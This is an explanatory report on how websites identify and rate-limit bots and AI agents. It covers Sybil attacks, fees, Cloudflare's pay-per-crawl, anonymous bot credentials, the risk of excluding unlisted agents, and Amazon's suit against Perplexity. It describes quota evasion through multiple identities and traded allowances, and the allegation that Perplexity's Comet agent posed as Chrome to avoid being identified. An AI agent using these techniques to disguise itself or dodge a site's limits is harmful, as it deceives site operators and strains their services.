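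This assumes that nobody else splits. If all 100 parties value the capacity equally and respond to each other in the same way, each ends up with about 119 domains and the same 1% share it started with. That share is worth £100 a month, and the domains cost £99.

A fee of £98 a month for each identity would stop parties from registering extra ones, but an honest party would also have to pay £98 for a share worth £100. The site could spare honest parties by making the first identity free, but it can't tell whether a new identity belongs to a party that already has one.

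Many sites give each identity a fixed limit, such as 500 requests an hour, instead of dividing up their capacity. A party with ten identities can then make ten times as many requests as an honest party with one, and each new identity adds the same amount until the server is full.

### Why a site can't tell how many visitors it has

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about networks where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for each other. Douceur assumed that no central authority vouches for anyone. In that case, the only way for a computer to check that two identities belong to different machines is to set them a task that one machine couldn't do alone.

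The task could be a puzzle. The checker sends a random number and asks for two more that make a standard calculation on all three give a result ending in, say, 20 binary zeros. Checking an answer takes one calculation, but the only way to find one is by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work.

Douceur proved that resource tests, such as computational puzzles, don't limit an attacker much, because an attacker with 10,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 10,000 participants. If a site sets a puzzle that an old laptop can solve, a data centre can pass as a large number of laptops.

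The checker also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for one identity after another and acquire any number of them. A website can't test all its visitors at once because they arrive at different times. It could require a new puzzle solution with every request, which would limit the total number of requests, but that limit would depend on visitors' computing power rather than on how many visitors there are.

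Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help either. If a new identity needs three accepted ones to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of new ones.

Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks. He pointed out that some systems rely on one implicitly, such as those that identify computers by domain name. Web Bot Auth also relies on domain names. The domain name system ensures that each name has only one holder, which is enough to recognise a bot. But one holder can register many names, so giving each name an equal share does not give each holder an equal share.

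An operator can also use identities one after another, dropping each when it gets a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. In its model, a large population plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, while a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 2 and the partner loses 1. In every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can freely take a new one.

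If players had to keep their names, they could sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who had just betrayed somebody. When players can change names freely, a traitor can return as a newcomer. To discourage this, the others have to treat newcomers worse than players with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", where newcomers cooperate and established players sometimes betray them.

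Distrusting newcomers is hard on real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. But Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than this if players sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious. When a tenth of the players leave each round, average earnings fall from about 1 to about 0.95.

The 5% loss is specific to their game, in which players meet in pairs and don't compete for a server. The reason for the dues also applies to websites, because a blocked operator can return under a new address.

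### Making a second identity cost more

A site can start newcomers on a low limit and make them earn a higher one. A developer working on Wikimedia's limits suggested treating accounts less than a week old, or with fewer than 1,000 edits, much like anonymous visitors. Other users might be allowed 100,000 requests in an hour but only 240,000 in a day. The daily limit would rarely affect a person who works in bursts, but a scraper running all night would soon reach it.

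This remedy gives honest newcomers slow service, and the waiting period does little against parallel identities because a scraper can register 991 addresses on the same day and wait a week for all of them. A requirement of 1,000 edits is better because the scraper has to do work for each account, although it might meet the requirement with worthless edits that volunteers have to undo.

The site could also put all new addresses in one pool with a tenth of its capacity. However many new addresses a scraper had, it could then take capacity only from other newcomers, not from established operators. If the pool allowed 100 requests a second, split equally among addresses, 20 honest new bots sharing it with a scraper's 980 addresses would get two requests a second between them.

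An entry fee charges for each identity directly. Friedman and Resnick like fees because charging newcomers can let players trust them from the start, but found that the right fee may not exist when some players are much richer than others. In their example, a fee hurts a poor player 100 times as much as a rich one. A fee high enough to stop rich players from betraying others and buying new names would cost poor players more than they could ever earn in the game, so the poor players stay out. Crawler operators also differ in wealth, and a fee that a large scraper would hardly notice could stop a student from running a research crawler.

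Friedman and Resnick also considered dividing the fees among the players. The average player would get her money back, but someone who stayed for only a few rounds would not, and others might stay just to collect the payments. A bot that visits a site once would also fail to recover its fee.

Rescorla and Barnes say that a body issuing credentials to bots might, for example, require a $100 payment. They warn that a bot could collect several credentials if registration is cheap. The scraper in the example would recover a one-off $100 fee in about a month.

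A deposit is easier on honest operators than a fee because they get it back. But if everyone gets it back, only the lost interest deters splitting. At 5% a year, a deposit would have to be about £23,500 per identity to cost its owner £98 a month. A smaller deposit could work if splitters lost theirs, but somebody would have to decide who had split. The scraper may keep each address within its limit and break no other rules, so the only offence to prove is that one party owns them all. Plain fees need no such judge, which Friedman and Resnick count as an advantage.

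Vetting is the remedy that follows from Douceur's result, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that researchers recommend it most often. The main objection, according to the survey, is that someone has to check applicants by hand or in person to make sure that nobody gets two identities, which is expensive and can cause delays. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

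Company registration papers aren't enough to make rate limits fair, because one person can own ten companies. Friedman and Resnick proposed limiting each person to one certificate in each setting, such as a group of related forums. They designed the certificate so that it needn't reveal the holder's name, but an issuer still has to check who she is before giving her one.

Volunteers can do the vetting, as they do when a wiki's community approves a bot, but the process takes up applicants' time. On Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, a contributor worried that people might give up on running a small analysis or making 1,000 edits if they first needed a discussion lasting a month or more. The reply was that the ordinary limits for logged-in bots should be enough for most such work, and that operators of busier bots could ask for an exemption. That seems right for 1,000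 edits, since a logged-in bot may make 10,000 requests an hour, but busier bots would still need someone's approval.

### Charging for each request

A site can remove the reason to split requests across identities by charging the same price for every request. At a tenth of a penny each, 10,000 requests cost £10 whether they come from one identity or ten. The price has to apply from the first request, though, because if each identity gets 1,000 free requests, a party with ten identities gets 10,000.

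Finding the right price is harder. A price that is too low still lets the server fill up, and one that is too high leaves capacity unused. An auction could find the price, but in some auctions bidders can also gain by using false names.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, tested the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a well-known design for auctions in which people can bid for several goods together. Each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. If nobody uses false names, bidders do best by bidding what the goods are worth to them.

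In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival will pay 12 for the pair but nothing for either one alone. Under one name, the bidder wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival loses. Under two names, it bids 7 for a different good with each. If it withdrew either bid, the rival would win the pair, worth 12, and the bidder's other bid, worth 7, would lose. The bidder therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5 under each name, or 10 for both goods.

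Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most and also prevent bidders from gaining by using false names. But the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does both if all the goods are identical and no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before.

Each additional request to a server is sometimes worth less to an agent than the one before. A search engine that has to give up 1,000 requests, for example, can skip its least important pages. But a booking agent needs one request to find a table, one to fill in the form and one to pay, and the first two are worth little without the third. A site that auctioned capacity to such agents would again have to worry about bidders using false names.

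A posted price is simpler, and Cloudflare's customers can already charge one. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* describes the scheme as it began in 2025. A site's owner sets a flat price per request and decides whether each AI crawler gets in free, pays or is blocked. If a crawler has to pay but hasn't offered to, it receives the price with the error code 402, "Payment Required". It can then agree to pay by repeating the request with an added header, and Cloudflare collects the money.

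The scheme depends on identification because someone has to be billed. In December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) began requiring the crawler's Web Bot Auth signature to also cover the header containing its price offer, so that nobody can change the price in transit. It also gave verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge, so they don't have to send requests to find out.

At first, a site had to charge the same for a page Cloudflare had already stored as for a search that kept the site's own server busy. Since June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026), sites have been able to vary the price by request and leave some pages free. A restaurant could charge more on Friday evenings, when its server is busiest. But if that server sets the price, it has to handle every request just to quote a price. A small program on Cloudflare's network can set the price instead.

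Cloudflare's scheme shows that a network can charge the crawlers it recognises, but not that charging reduces a site's load or that many crawlers pay. A scraper that passes for a human visitor isn't charged. Charging also allocates capacity by ability to pay, so a rich operator can still buy most of it unless the site sets a limit as well. Operators pay the charge initially, but Nadia ends up paying if her assistant's operator passes on the cost.

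In 2026 Cloudflare began moving away from charging per request. Its *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is testing a replacement, Pay Per Use, with AI companies including You.com and Ceramic.ai. Under Ceramic's model, publishers can earn money when their content appears in its search results.

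Charging crawlers only when they use a page may reward writers more fairly, but it does less to protect servers. A crawler could fetch the same page a thousand times without paying for those fetches, so the site would again need a quota, and operators could get a larger allowance by using several names.

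## Rate-limiting agents without learning who they are

A site can cap each bot's requests without knowing which bot is which, if every bot carries an anonymous credential. This is a cryptographic token that proves its holder belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. "Anonymous Bot Authentication", a draft by Rescorla and Barnes (second version, 19 July 2026), explains how bots could use such tokens.

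One concern is that a site that recognises every bot can block those that work in the public interest as easily as it blocks scrapers. A housing website, for example, might shut out a bot that checks it for discrimination, and a shop might shut out one that compares prices. People would also find it harder to fetch web pages anonymously with automated tools.

### From registration to a spent credential

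Suppose two bots want to read the restaurant's pages. One is Nadia's assistant. The other belongs to a newspaper that is checking whether restaurants raise their deposits at weekends, and the restaurant would block it if it could pick it out. Under Rescorla and Barnes's design, the bots would get access as follows:

1. Each bot registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots. The anchor might check that the operator is a registered company or owns a domain name.
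2. The anchor gives each bot an endorsement, a signed statement that the bot meets its policy.
3. On its first visit, each bot proves to the restaurant's moderator that it holds an endorsement from this anchor, without showing which one. The moderator is the service that controls access, and either the restaurant or a company working with it can run it.
4. Each bot also sends a code called a nullifier, so that the moderator can refuse a bot that has already used its endorsement there in the same period.
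5. The moderator issues a credential with a usage limit, such as 500 requests a day.
6. The bot spends the credential as it makes requests. When it reaches the limit, the moderator can block it.

The moderator can set a higher limit for an anchor that vets busy crawlers than for one that vets small tools, but it can't give two bots from the same anchor different limits because it can't tell them apart.

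Step 3 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Nadia has a red card and a green card, and her colour-blind friend Tom thinks they are identical. Tom puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the cards were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Tom is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which card is red.

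The bot's proof uses mathematics instead of cards and fits into one message. It shows the moderator that the bot has a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself, which the moderator could recognise on the next visit, like a serial number.

A bot computes its nullifier from a secret tied to its endorsement, the site's domain name and the current period. The proof also shows that the bot did this calculation correctly, so it can't invent a new code for each visit. With periods of one day, the codes might look like this:

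| Bot | Site | Day | Nullifier | Moderator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's assistant | Restaurant | 1 October | 4c19 | Issues a credential |
| Newspaper's bot | Restaurant | 1 October | b7e2 | Issues a credential |
| Nadia's assistant | Restaurant | 1 October | 4c19 | Refuses, because it has seen this code |
| Nadia's assistant | Restaurant | 2 October | 90fa | Issues a credential |

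The moderator never sees the first column. It can see that two endorsed bots came on 1 October and that one of them tried to get a second credential, but not which bot was the newspaper's. It also can't link 4c19 and 90fa to the same bot. The anchor must not have the bots' secrets, because it could then compute their codes and help the restaurant identify them.

The credential has to be anonymous too. If a bot showed that it had 437 requests left and then 436, the moderator could link the two visits. The design therefore uses Anonymous Credit Tokens, which keep the balance hidden. The bot proves only that it has enough left, and the moderator cancels the old credential and returns a new one with the amount used deducted. The bot sends a zero-knowledge proof of its endorsement once to get a credential it can use many times, because sending such a proof with every request would take far more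 computing power and bandwidth.

### What the site gives up

Rescorla and Barnes accept that their design can't support any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved. The table compares the design with signed requests under Web Bot Auth.

| What the site or bot wants | Signed requests | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Yes, by the operator's address | Yes, by endorsement |
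| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as working for a charity | Yes, if the site can check the operator | Yes, if an anchor checks it |
| Admit only bots that take part in a scheme, such as paying for access | Yes | Yes |
| Allow or block one particular bot | Yes, until it changes its address | No |
| Audit what one bot did | Yes | No |
| Build up a record of one bot's conduct | Yes | No, the anchor has to assess it |
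| Match a bot to its rule in robots.txt | Yes, if the site knows its domain | No |
| Recognise a service that works for the site | Yes | No |
| Show bots different pages from humans | Yes, for bots that sign | Perhaps, if the anchor endorses only bots |
| Keep a bot's visits from being linked | No | Yes, unless something else links them |

Rescorla and Barnes do acknowledge that some versions of allow lists and deny lists would work if there were many anchors with different policies. If one anchor endorsed only newspapers, for example, the restaurant could block them all by refusing that anchor. But an anchor with a single member would identify that member, so each finer distinction between anchors reduces privacy somewhat.

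### Limits for users instead of operators

The draft alone doesn't stop popular assistants from getting too small a share, because an operator with one endorsement gets one allowance for all its customers.

An endorsement for each user would be fairer. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the system that Rescorla and Barnes build on, and it allows an agent to present its user's credential. An anchor could be any service that already has reason to trust Nadia, such as one where she has an account or has paid for something. The restaurant could then give each user an equal share without asking operators how many users they have. If Nadia's two assistants used the same endorsement, they would split one share.

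The moderator could also reduce Nadia's balance if her assistant misbehaved. The credential wouldn't show whether she or the assistant was visiting, so a site that wanted to know would have to ask agents to use separate anchors.

### Ways around the limit

Bots that visit different sites can trade their allowances. Suppose the restaurant and a hotel each allow 500 requests a day per endorsement. If one bot uses only the restaurant's site and another only the hotel's, they can swap their unused allowances, and each can make 1,000 requests at the site it uses. With ten bots and ten such sites, each bot could make 5,000. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this weakness but don't offer a remedy. An operator that lent out its Web Bot Auth key would risk more, because the borrower's conduct would go on the operator's record.

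A bot can also collect several endorsements, so the limit still works only if an extra identity costs more than it earns. A site that used named signatures might notice a hundred new addresses behaving alike, but anonymous credentials hide that pattern.

The more anchors a site accepts, the more requests a single bot can make. In Schlesinger and colleagues' formula, someone who can make X requests with each credential and has E endorsements gets X × E requests. A restaurant that accepts four anchors would therefore give 2,000 requests a day to a bot that had joined all four. If it accepted only one, it would turn away honest bots that had registered elsewhere. Schlesinger and colleagues leave this tradeoff to each site. Proof of personhood, which aims to give each human exactly one credential, might help with agents that act for people but wouldn't suit a company's crawler.

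These rate limits depend on anchors rationing their endorsements. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a version that works with digital documents people already hold, even if the issuer knows nothing about the scheme. This would make the scheme easier to start, but nothing would cap the number of endorsements one person could get. Someone who stole an anchor's key could also produce as many as they liked.

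### One bad bot in the group

Suppose an anchor has endorsed 200 bots, and one of them tries stolen passwords on the restaurant's login page. The restaurant can't use the bot's credentials to link one attempt to the next, so it may not notice the attack. If it does notice, it can lower the rate limit for all 200 bots or stop accepting the anchor, but either choice also restricts the 199 bots that did nothing wrong.

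MoLE's gentler remedy is for the moderator to answer a clearly abusive request with a credential that has a lower balance, or with none at all, which cuts off the bot without identifying it. This works well if a single request is enough to reveal the bot, such as an obvious scam post. It works badly against bots trying stolen passwords, because forgetful customers also send wrong passwords. The penalty may also be short, since the bot can reuse the same endorsement when the next period begins. Using monthly periods instead of daily ones would make the penalty last longer, but the moderator would have to store a month's worth of used codes.

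Only the anchor can expel the bot permanently. Rescorla and Barnes make anchors responsible for assessing bots, but an anchor doesn't see what its members do at the restaurant, and the restaurant can't tell it which member to investigate. Rescorla and Barnes don't resolve this difficulty, and the anchor and the restaurant may have to rely on IP addresses and other evidence from outside the scheme.

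MoLE makes this harder by hiding the anchor as well. The moderator learns only that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it accepts, so it may not know which anchor to drop. Schlesinger and colleagues intend to measure the rate of abuse through each anchor, and they count on this to encourage sites to try new anchors. The section on how to measure it was still unwritten in their July draft.

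### Picking one bot out of the group

A credential hides a bot only among the bots that could have presented it. If an anchor has endorsed only two bots, one of them the newspaper's, and the restaurant knows that the other doesn't run at night, it can tell that a visit at 3 a.m. came from the newspaper's bot. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that the companies that make agents' software could prevent the software from using a credential until enough other agents hold the same kind.

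An anchor or a site can also make the group smaller on purpose. A dishonest anchor could use a different key for each bot, so that each is in a group of one. A site could change the list of anchors it accepts from visit to visit and work out a bot's anchor from which lists the bot can satisfy. It could also add made-up anchors to the list, so that the group looks larger than it is. Publishing everyone's keys and lists in a shared log would help bots detect different versions, but they would still need to check that each anchor was real.

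Timing can reveal links between steps that the cryptography hides. If a bot obtains a credential and uses it a second later, the moderator can guess that the same bot did both. The leak is worse if the bot fetches its endorsement only when a site requires one, because the anchor may know exactly who the bot is and when it requested the endorsement. Bots can avoid this by getting endorsements in advance and waiting before they use a new credential.

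Rescorla and Barnes also want each nullifier to depend on the site, but they note that MoLE's calculation seems to leave the site out. A bot would then send the same code to the restaurant and the hotel on the same day. They point out that this could prevent the bot from using one endorsement at both. It would also let the two sites recognise the bot by comparing their lists.

Even perfect cryptography wouldn't hide a bot that always used the same IP address, or prevent the browser fingerprinting that let Fayolle and colleagues tell six agents apart. A crawler with its own published block of addresses would gain almost no anonymity from these credentials, while an assistant in a widely used browser on a shared address might gain a good deal.

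### Anchors as gatekeepers

Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to certificate authorities, the relatively few organisations that vouch for millions of secure websites. Each anchor would publish its policy, and each site would choose which policies to accept. A large content delivery network could act as its own anchor, but a small site realistically couldn't, since most bots wouldn't bother to register with it.

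Bots benefit from having few anchors, because they have fewer places to register and larger groups to hide in. But those few anchors would have a lot of power. Anyone with a domain can publish a key under Web Bot Auth without asking permission, whereas under the anonymous scheme, a newspaper that the main anchors rejected would lose its credentials for every site that relied on them. A network that acted as the anchor for thousands of sites could refuse a bot at all of them, though it couldn't single the bot out at one customer's site unless that site had its own moderator.

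MoLE separates the parties that vouch for visitors from those that control access, partly to avoid this concentration. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that large moderators would still have an advantage. A moderator that covers more sites sees more behaviour, and if those sites share one limit, an attacker can do less damage in total.

Anonymity also protects the newspaper's bot only if the restaurant wants to admit others in its group. The restaurant would lose customers by refusing the group's anchor if most members were booking assistants, but would lose little business if most were scrapers and watchdogs. Well-known crawlers such as Googlebot already get in under their own names, so their operators have little reason to join, which could leave the groups with many of the bots that sites value least.

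### From Privacy Pass to the IETF's bot group

The idea comes from Privacy Pass, a system that lets people prove they have earned some trust without being tracked. For example, a person might solve one CAPTCHA and receive several tokens that let her skip later ones. Minutes of a March 2020 meeting (IETF, 2020) describe the system's purpose as providing proofs of trust, and the main standards were published in June 2024.

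An ordinary Privacy Pass token works once. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a later addition, let the holder use one credential up to a fixed number of times. Rescorla and Barnes based the first version of their draft on these credentials in April 2026. Schlesinger and colleagues found two gaps in Privacy Pass. A site had no private way to rely on someone else's existing trust in a visitor, and it couldn't adjust that trust as the visitor behaved well or badly.

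MoLE is their attempt to fill both gaps. According to Schlesinger (2026), it took shape in May 2026 at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office, where the main aim was to spare people repeated checks as they moved between sites. Participants thought that agents in browsers should benefit too. Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published the drafts on 6 July, and within two weeks Rescorla and Barnes had rebuilt their own design on top of those drafts.

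None of this is ready to use. Rescorla and Barnes warn at the start of their draft that it has not yet had significant security analysis. *MoLE Protocols*, by Schlesinger and colleagues, does not yet settle how a moderator would state the cost of a request, and its privacy and security sections are largely lists of problems to write about. The privacy properties described above are therefore goals, and nobody has shown that the combined system achieves them.

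Rescorla had raised the underlying objection before either draft existed. At a meeting of the bot group in November 2025, he said that he didn't care what happened to the bots but wanted to preserve anonymous browsing, according to minutes from IETF (2025). He urged the group to work on protecting sites from heavy traffic instead of helping them discriminate between bots. Martin Thomson, another participant, saw it as a reputation problem, in which sites could offer some bots better service.

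The choice between names and anonymous credentials depends largely on what a site's operator is trying to do. An operator who only wants to keep the server running needs to count requests, and can do that with anonymous credentials if endorsements are scarce. Rewarding good behaviour over months, or knowing whom to call when something goes wrong, requires a name.

The group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) set aside 40 minutes for each approach, twice what the anonymous proposal had received in April. The two camps also overlap, since Meunier helped write both MoLE and the draft on signed requests. But the group's purpose, as set by IETF, is to help bots prove whom they belong to, which suits signatures better. By late November, the group appears to have adopted only the draft on signed requests. MoLE has its own mailing list, which IETF set up outside any working group.

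## Whether identification leads to the exclusion of agents

A site that can recognise a bot can also refuse it. Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials partly for this reason, and some critics expect refusals to spread well beyond scrapers. Their worry runs in three steps:

1. Once some bots can prove who they are, sites refuse all the others.
2. Few sites keep their own list of approved bots, so content delivery networks and card schemes decide who is on it.
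3. Small developers, archives, researchers and people who use assistive tools aren't on the list, and lose access to much of the web.

### Why a shop would turn away unlisted agents

Sites began refusing bots before bots signed their requests. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?*, nearly 60% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler in robots.txt by May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023. Reputable sites banned an average of 15.5 AI crawlers by name.

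Those sites list the bots they don't want and admit everyone else. The critics fear that sites will instead list the only bots they admit. Shops have had little reason to keep such a list, because blocking unknown bots could turn away customers. Signatures and registries give shops more reason to keep one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that orders from agents earn a shop £200 a day, while bots cost it £50 a day in server load and fraud. If the shop can't tell bots apart, it makes £150 by admitting them all and nothing by blocking them all. But if registered agents bring in £190 of the £200 and cause only £5 of the cost, the shop makes £185 by admitting only them. It gives up £10 a day in earnings, which is little to the shop but possibly all the business that new developers' agents do there. The shop excludes those agents only because checking them one by one would cost more than they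 bring in.

A shop that tries to block unlisted bots can't block them all, since some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence. The bots most likely to be blocked are therefore those that identify themselves as bots but haven't registered.

### Who keeps the list

Cloudflare has long kept a list of verified bots, which its customers can let past their bot protection. As of 2025, an applicant had to identify its bot by signature or by published addresses, explain the bot's purpose and respect robots.txt. The bot also needed a minimum amount of traffic, which can be difficult for newcomers. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category called signed agents, for user-directed agents that sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. A valid signature doesn't by itself put an operator on either list. Cloudflare decides what to list and can later remove a bot, as it did with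 Perplexity's crawler.

A listed bot may still be blocked. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Owners can change the setting, but many will never look at it, so Cloudflare in effect decides their sites' policy. Cloudflare also stands to gain when crawlers need permission, because it runs a pay-per-crawl scheme.

Shops may soon be able to use the card networks' lists in the same way. Lohe and Allen announced that Cloudflare would offer shops a ready-made rule that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past their other bot defences. The rule is meant for shops that want to block most automated traffic without losing sales, like the shop in the example with invented figures.

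Networks and card schemes keep lists of approved agents, and at least one network has planned a rule that would exclude agents in the way critics fear. But there are several lists, and a shop can accept agents from more than one or switch the rule off. Mastercard also urges merchants not to block uncertified agents. Still, having several lists means making several applications, which is easier for a company with millions of users than for a developer working alone.

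### Who would lose access

EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), written with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations, opposes letting websites use anti-hacking law to forbid tools they dislike. It describes what the public could lose if websites had that power. The brief is not about signed requests, but many of its examples apply to them too.

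Identification can make it easier to exclude archive crawlers. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine depends on bots that copy public pages, and its crawler gives its own name, so sites can easily block it. The New York Times has done so because AI companies could take the newspaper's articles from the archive. Signing the crawler's requests would have made no difference.

Some research fails if the bot identifies itself, even when nobody refuses it. A company that recognises an investigator's program, for example, can show it better results than ordinary customers get. ProPublica's journalists wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Another study used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less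 likely to be accepted than identical guests with distinctively white names.

Other researchers need users to grant access to their accounts. The Knight Institute told the same court that journalists study platforms with browser extensions and similar tools that volunteers allow into their accounts, much as a shopper allows an agent to use theirs.

EFF also warns that websites could forbid password managers and screen readers. Anti-hacking law threatens these tools more than lists of signed bots do. A screen reader reads out a page that the browser has already fetched, so it sends no requests of its own for the site to check. The lists are a greater threat to a blind customer whose unlisted agent clicks through a booking form for her. If the restaurant blocks unlisted agents, she can't use hers, and filling in the form by hand may be much harder for her than for Nadia.

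According to EFF, Facebook threatened in 2020 to use anti-hacking laws against the makers of the Friendly Social Browser, a program that changes how Facebook looks. That was five years before the first draft of Web Bot Auth, so large companies could already intimidate small developers without it.

In all these cases, people either could lose access or lost it for other reasons. Nobody appears to have counted the bots that sites turn away for not being on a list. The third step of the worry is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the lists themselves.

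### An open standard and closed lists

Defenders of Web Bot Auth can point out that it needs no central registry, since anyone with a domain can publish a key without permission from Cloudflare or Visa.

This addresses the fear that somebody will control who may have an identity, but not the fear about admission, because a site or network can check signatures from everyone and still let in only ten operators. Similarly, anyone can run a mail server and sign its messages, but a few large providers control whether most people see them through their spam filters.

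The IETF group's founders discussed this risk, and their wording about it grew weaker as the charter developed. The table compares an early draft of the charter with the text the IETF approved in October 2025.

| Subject | Early draft | Approved charter |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | The group should pay particular attention to barriers for new bots and sites | The group will consider the added burden on bots and sites in general |
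| Concentration | The design should not introduce new "choke points" around bots' identity | The group will take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" |
| Openness of the web | The group's operating advice will address it | The same |
| Reputation | The group won't work on sharing bots' reputations | The group won't work on tracking or assigning reputations |

The change from "choke points" to "bottlenecks" came before the formal review, since the version the IETF sent out for comment already used the new word. A choke point lets someone stop others from passing, while a bottleneck may only slow traffic, so an engineer could avoid every bottleneck and still leave one company in control. The approved text also no longer specifically mentions newcomers, who have the most to lose.

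Still, the stronger wording would have changed little, because neither version covers the lists that networks keep. Even if the group designed a protocol with no choke points, one could appear in the software that uses it. As of early September 2026, the group had not published its promised advice on openness.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The most important legal dispute about an agent's identity concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to put a name in the User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

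Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, after technical blocks and a warning letter failed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to identify its agent's activity. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It said that it required all AI agents to identify themselves and that other companies had complied, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

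Browsers built on Chrome's software often keep its name, but Amazon wanted a sign that the Assistant and not the customer was clicking.

Perplexity answered in a blog post that its agent "works for the user, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown*. On this view, a shop has no more right to question a customer's assistant than to question the customer. Perplexity also suggested that advertising was a motive for the suit, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

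In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

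At the June hearing, the judges could see merit in both sides' arguments. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, Stockopedia reports.

### Who visits Amazon when an agent shops

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed them at all. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court understood the technology:

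1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page and the customer's instructions to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the Assistant what to do next on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or company. It called the Assistant a tool, "however advanced", and held that the customer entered Amazon's site by using it. Since the CFAA is also a criminal law, the court resolved doubts in Perplexity's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for helping an agent get in.

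The argument works fairly well for the federal law, where access means entering a computer system. It's weaker for the Californian law, which defines access more broadly to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers choose what the Assistant clicks, so they arguably cause the input. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court accepted that the Californian definition may be wider but still treated the customer as the person responsible.

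The earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers, and mostly considered whether it had authorisation. The court decided the Perplexity case on the location of the computer that contacted Amazon.

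According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stood (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then rewrote its suit. It now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

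At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the new suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case is still undecided.

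### What the ruling means for identification

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on who "accesses" Amazon under the two anti-hacking laws, and expressly left open other claims, such as those under tort law. So it didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself, whether Comet's use of Chrome's name was deceptive, or whether Amazon could require it to use a different name.

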